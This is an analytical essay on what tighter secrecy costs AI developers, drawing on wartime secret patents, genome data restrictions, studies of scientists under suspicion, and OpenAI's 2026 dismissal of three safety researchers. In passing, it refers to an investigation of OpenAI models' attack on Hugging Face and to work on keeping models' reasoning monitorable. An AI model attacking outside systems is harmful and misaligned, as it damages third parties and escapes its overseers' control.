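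Courts in California wouldn't usually grant even a late order of this kind without evidence that the person had taken something. Developers there have to rely more on limiting what people learn, as Groves's compartments did for most of his workers. They also have to be careful about copying the crackdown at the weapons laboratories. A physicist who left Los Alamos because of polygraph tests might go to a university and would still be bound by secrecy laws for life, but an AI researcher who is tired of searches and suspicion can take what they know to a nearby competitor.

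## What tighter secrecy costs research, safety work and staff

A developer that tightens secrecy can lose researchers who resign. Those who stay may repeat each other's work and miss each other's mistakes, and outsiders have less to check. These losses are harder to see than a stolen file, so a company can easily overlook them when it decides how strict to be.

### The case against closing down

Compartments slow research because people wait for approvals and repeat experiments that colleagues have already run but they can't see. Suppose the slowdown is 10%. If the computing power needed for a given result would otherwise halve every eight months, it would instead halve about every 8.9 months. After two years, the developer would need about 23% more computing power for the same result than a rival that had kept to the old pace without copying anyone.

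The same compartments can still be worthwhile against a rival that does copy. If they lengthen the delay before each leak from six months to a year, the copier needs about 2.5 times the developer's computing power, up from 1.7 times. The 10% figure is invented, but the example suggests that secrecy makes more sense for a developer that mainly fears imitators than for one in a close race with a company that has good ideas of its own.

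Secrecy also leaves more errors in place. Nevo's arithmetic about long access lists also gives a reason to lengthen them, because each extra reader might notice a flaw. In the table, each ordinary reader of some training code has a 1% chance of noticing a serious flaw, and an attacker has a 0.1% chance of compromising each reader in a year.

| Who can read the code | Chance that someone notices the flaw | Yearly chance that an attacker compromises someone |
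|---|---|---|
| 500 staff | 99% | 39% |
| 100 staff | 63% | 10% |
| 20 staff | 18% | 2% |
| Five assigned reviewers, each with a 20% chance of noticing | 67% | 0.5% |

The last row suggests that a developer can shorten the list and still find flaws if it asks a few capable people to look hard. But it has to know which code to give them, and sometimes the person who finds a flaw is someone nobody would have thought to ask.

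The Manhattan Project came close to a serious accident because of secrecy. In a 1975 lecture, physicist Richard Feynman recalled that the Army hadn't told staff at the uranium plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, what the material was for. The physicist Emilio Segrè visited and realized that the way the plant handled enriched uranium could set off a chain reaction. The officers in charge knew roughly how much uranium a bomb needed, but not that a much smaller amount could be dangerous in water. Feynman went to Oak Ridge to explain the physics, and engineers redesigned the plant. This is one man's recollection thirty years later, but it is a clear case of people being unable to work safely without information that had been kept from them.

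Restrictions can also make a job less attractive. In a 2004 study, the economist Scott Stern compared the job offers each young biologist received and found that employers who let them publish tended to pay less. An AI developer that forbids publishing may have to pay more, or lose researchers who want to publish. Miles Brundage, who led policy research at OpenAI, left in October 2024 and said it had become hard for him to publish on subjects he thought important. Another researcher later left and accused the company of suppressing research, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*. OpenAI denied this and said it had expanded its economic research. Both complaints were about what the company let people publish, so they are weak evidence of how researchers would react to restrictions on access inside the company.

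### Secret patents and the human genome

The best historical evidence on the harms of secrecy comes from American patents. During World War II, the US patent office ordered inventors to keep more than 11,000 patent applications secret, then lifted almost all the orders when the war ended. *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Daniel Gross, 2023) examines what happened to the inventions and to the firms that filed the applications.

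Firms moved their patenting away from the technical fields in which they had received secrecy orders, and the effect lasted until at least 1960. The orders also held back commercial use of the inventions and later work that built on them. In an earlier version of the study, secret patents filed in 1945 received 15% more citations from later patents than secret patents filed in 1940, according to ITIF's *Fact of the Week* (2019). The orders ended together, so the 1940 inventions had been secret for about five years longer. Inventions from 1945 may also have been in more active fields, so the difference may not be due to secrecy alone.

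Gross also concluded that the orders, despite their drawbacks, appear to have kept sensitive technology out of public view, so the findings don't clearly favor either side of the argument.

The study applies only partly to AI developers. It measures the effect of secrecy between an inventor and the rest of the world, and the developers that stopped publishing their methods have already done that harm to the field. It doesn't measure the effect of hiding one team's work from another in the same company. A firm under a secrecy order also couldn't get its patent until the order ended, which gave it a commercial reason to work on something else.

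Milder restrictions can hold back research too. In *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (2013), Heidi Williams studied genes that the company Celera sequenced before the public Human Genome Project did. Celera let academics see its data but restricted its use and redistribution, and charged companies for access. These restrictions lasted at most two years for any gene, but Williams estimated that they reduced later research and product development on those genes by 20–30%. This resembles a company where a researcher may see a colleague's results but has to ask first and accept conditions. However, scientists outside Celera could pick a different gene, whereas a manager can tell an employee to go through the approvals.

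### Scientists under suspicion

The China Initiative was a US Justice Department program against economic espionage that began in November 2018. Prosecutors also used it to charge university scientists, often for not disclosing links to China rather than for stealing secrets, and several of those cases failed. The department ended the program in February 2022, after critics accused it of singling out people of Chinese descent.

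Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities between December 2021 and March 2022 for *Caught in the Crossfire* (2023). About 72% said they didn't feel safe as academic researchers, and 61% had thought about leaving the country. Of those who had won federal grants, 45% now wanted to avoid applying for them. The most worried scientists were probably the most likely to answer, so the percentages may be too high for Chinese American scientists as a whole. Also, far more people think about leaving than actually leave.

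*The Impact of US–China Tensions on US Science* (2024), by Ruixue Jia and colleagues, studies scientists' productivity after the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research, began investigating foreign ties in 2018. It uses the publications of more than 113,000 scientists from 2010 to 2021 to compare those who had worked with colleagues in China with those who had worked with colleagues in other foreign countries. After the investigations began, scientists with collaborators in China became less productive relative to the others, especially when highly cited papers were given more weight. This is better evidence of lost research than a survey, though some of the decline may have come from losing Chinese collaborators rather than from fear.

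Both studies show what can happen when an employer or government treats a whole group of people as suspects, though neither covers passwords, compartments or approval rules. AI developers would have a lot to lose by treating a group this way. MacroPolo, a research group, estimated that in 2022 people with first degrees from China made up 38% of the top AI researchers at US institutions, slightly more than those with first degrees from the United States. A rule that applies to everyone with access to the weights, wherever they come from, should cause much less of this harm.

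Monitoring can backfire even when it applies to everyone. In 2022, Chase Thiel and colleagues described an experiment in which people who knew that software was monitoring them cheated more on a task than people who didn't expect to be monitored. The researchers attributed this to monitored people feeling less responsible for their own conduct. The effect was weaker when people thought their employer treated them fairly. Cheating on a short task is very different from stealing a training method, but the result is a reason to doubt that more monitoring always reduces risk.

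### What RAND's experts disagreed about

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that the measures likely to hurt productivity, collaboration and company culture were highly controversial among their experts. Experts who wanted strong security generally accepted that it would have major drawbacks, and those who stressed the drawbacks generally accepted that the threat was serious enough to require strong security. They disagreed about whether a particular organization would gain enough protection to justify the disruption.

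How much secrecy is justified depends heavily on what the organization is protecting. A company may be justified in restricting access to a whole building to protect a method that saves it a billion dollars of computing and that no customer could detect in the product, but even a locked folder is probably not justified for a method that rivals will work out within three months of release. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues leave these judgments to the developers. They expect the tradeoff to be harder for insights than for weights, because protecting knowledge that people carry in their heads means restricting much more of their daily work.

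RAND didn't report how many experts took each side, and nobody measured the loss of productivity. Even a panel of mostly security experts expected serious drawbacks, but AI researchers might well have judged the balance differently.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Safety researchers' work is especially hard to compartmentalize. They often need to know how colleagues trained a model, because the training method can affect whether anyone can monitor the model's reasoning. That method may also be one of the company's most valuable secrets. Some safety work also requires talking to outside auditors or people at rival companies.

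OpenAI dismissed three safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, around the end of September 2026. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of its models' attack on Hugging Face. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit OpenAI had brought in to examine the incident independently. Wang was a program manager.

According to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026), OpenAI said its investigation confirmed that the three researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". The company later described a pattern of misconduct with several violations. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" but gave no further details.

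*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) describes the researchers' October 8 reply, a four-page letter and separate posts. Korbak said OpenAI told him, only verbally, that it fired him over how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Wang said OpenAI accused her of accessing an executive's email, but that the company had given her that access for recruiting and its IT department never acted on her request to remove it. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems monitorable, and the letter said he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes OpenAI fired all three researchers for putting safety ahead of the company's short-term interests. The three also denied being the source of a September article in The Information about whether OpenAI could monitor its latest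 Astra model.

A letter that 20 House Democrats sent to OpenAI on October 29 gave further details. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, OpenAI had reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research. OpenAI suspected the researchers of leaking model designs to an outside expert, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026). The researchers say they never gave OpenAI's confidential information to anyone outside the company. The dismissals came more than a week before the arrest of the engineer accused of recording meetings, although Free Press Journal says they followed it.

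Nobody disputes that OpenAI dismissed all three, that it gave their handling of information as the reason, or that Korbak's work included contact with METR. The rest depends on evidence OpenAI hasn't published. It may have a fair reason for not publishing it, since explaining a leak can reveal what leaked. Disappearing messages are a problem for a security team because they leave nothing to review, but many people use them for ordinary privacy, so their use alone is weak evidence of a leak.

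The two accounts may differ partly over what counts as confidential. A researcher may believe that a document is safe to share without its technical details, while the company considers the whole subject secret. Clear written rules and permissions that expire would have helped. If Wang's account is right, automatic expiry would have removed her access to the executive's email when the recruiting ended.

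The dismissals could discourage other staff from sharing information even if OpenAI was right. People who work with outside safety groups know that three colleagues lost their jobs over how they handled information, but not which action led to the dismissals. To be safe, they may say less to everyone, including auditors the company has invited in. The three researchers wrote that they feared OpenAI might use their dismissals to justify giving outside auditors less access. In *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, Nolan (2026) argues that AI labs alone now decide what the public learns about their safety incidents.

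OpenAI's dismissal of Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024 led to a similar dispute over whether he was fired for his memo to the board about weak security. *OpenAI #8*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes him as saying that the human resources department gave him an official warning for the memo and called worrying about Chinese espionage racist and unconstructive. If his account is accurate, the company confused concern about a foreign government with suspicion of colleagues because of their ancestry, and punished someone for reporting a weakness in its security.

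### How confidentiality rules silence warnings

Warning people about a secret project often means revealing part of it. Someone who thinks a training method is dangerous may have to describe it before anyone can judge the concern, which could break a confidentiality agreement. Most people in that position will probably say nothing, especially if they aren't certain they are right.

Companies can also give staff a financial reason to stay silent. Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher who left in 2024, refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company, risking nearly $2 million in shares. OpenAI backed down after press coverage (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). That June, he and 12 other current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind said in an open letter that broad confidentiality agreements stopped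 them from voicing concerns. In July, five senators demanded information from OpenAI after anonymous whistleblowers complained about the company to the US securities regulator, according to Whistleblower Network News.

Ordinary whistleblower law mostly protects people who report lawbreaking. Federal trade-secret law, for example, lets a person reveal a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation. But training a dangerous model may be legal, so an employee who reports it may not be protected. Retaliation is also difficult to prove. OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said it dismissed her for sex discrimination against a colleague, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues point out that almost nobody in her position could prove the real reason.

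Unlike most laws, California's SB 53 also protects warnings about legal activity. Staff can report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. But this protection covers only staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team may not qualify. It also doesn't cover telling a reporter or an independent researcher. Even if the three researchers had told Greenblatt about a serious danger, this part of the law probably wouldn't have protected them.

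Congress was considering wider protections in August 2026. In September, efforts to pass binding AI safeguards stalled there, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

A safe way to report concerns also helps a company keep its secrets. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list whistleblower reporting and protection among the insider defenses in their second security level. An employee who trusts an internal channel has less reason to go to a newspaper, and may use the channel to report a colleague who is copying files or a manager who ignores a security flaw. The signatories of the 2024 letter, which VentureBeat published in full, agreed that people should first raise concerns through an anonymous process that reaches the board, regulators and an independent expert body, if such a process exists.

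Compartments make it harder to report a concern anonymously. If only five people know about a project, an anonymous report about it must have come from one of them, and the access logs may narrow the list further. For its most secret work, a company can't rely on anonymity and needs to protect people it can identify, for example by requiring a board member to approve the dismissal of anyone who has recently reported a concern. The person who receives the reports also needs permission to enter any compartment, or a manager could hide a problem by classifying it.

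### Ways to lower the cost

A developer can strictly guard its weights and a few methods while leaving most other work open. American rules on pathogens now work this way, and RAND's separate scales for weights and insights allow for it. But Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that protecting a few "crown jewels" may not be enough to secure insights, because the most valuable ones are often easy to pass on and useful to many teams.

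The wartime patents offer some support for selective secrecy. The government ordered secrecy for only a few percent of the applications filed in those years, and those inventions seem to have stayed secret. But firms still moved away from the restricted fields. At an AI developer, good researchers might similarly avoid the closed projects, which are supposed to be the most important. A company could offset this with pay or internal recognition, but nobody appears to have tested whether that works.

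The evidence for giving people supervised access is better. The US Census Bureau lets approved researchers analyze confidential records in secure centers, where staff check every result before it leaves. In a 2023 working paper, Abhishek Nagaraj and Matteo Tranchero found that economists who worked with data published more articles in top journals after one of these centers opened nearby. This shows that people can do excellent research under strict supervision, but it also suggests that inconvenient access puts them off. Census records change slowly, and a table of results is easy to check. A safety researcher whose experiments keep changing would find the same arrangement much more frustrating.

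A developer can also let outsiders examine a sensitive incident, as OpenAI did with METR, which published a detailed report in late August 2026. But in September the office of Texas congressman Greg Casar (2026) complained about the investigation's "limited scope" and that OpenAI hadn't released its logs. Publishing raw logs could expose the company's methods or help an attacker, so a reasonable alternative is to let the auditor read all of them and publish its conclusions. The company and the auditor should agree in writing on what staff may tell the auditor and whom staff can ask when they're unsure. If Korbak's account is right, it shows what can happen to an employee caught between the company and the auditor when those limits are unclear.

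Tools that make the secure way of working the easiest one would help everyone. Google told the journalist Brian Krebs in 2018 that none of its more than 85,000 employees had lost a work account to phishing since early 2017, when it began requiring them to log in with physical security keys. Touching a key is also quicker than typing in a code, so staff had little reason to avoid it. But the keys protect against outsiders who phish for passwords, not against a dishonest employee who has been issued a key.

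There is much less evidence about the tools that would matter most against insiders, such as compartments that open automatically when someone joins a project. Automatic access should be faster than asking three colleagues for permission. No AI developer seems to have published how long its researchers wait for access, how many requests it refuses or how often people repeat an experiment they weren't allowed to see. A developer could collect all three numbers from its own records and use them to decide which restrictions to loosen first.
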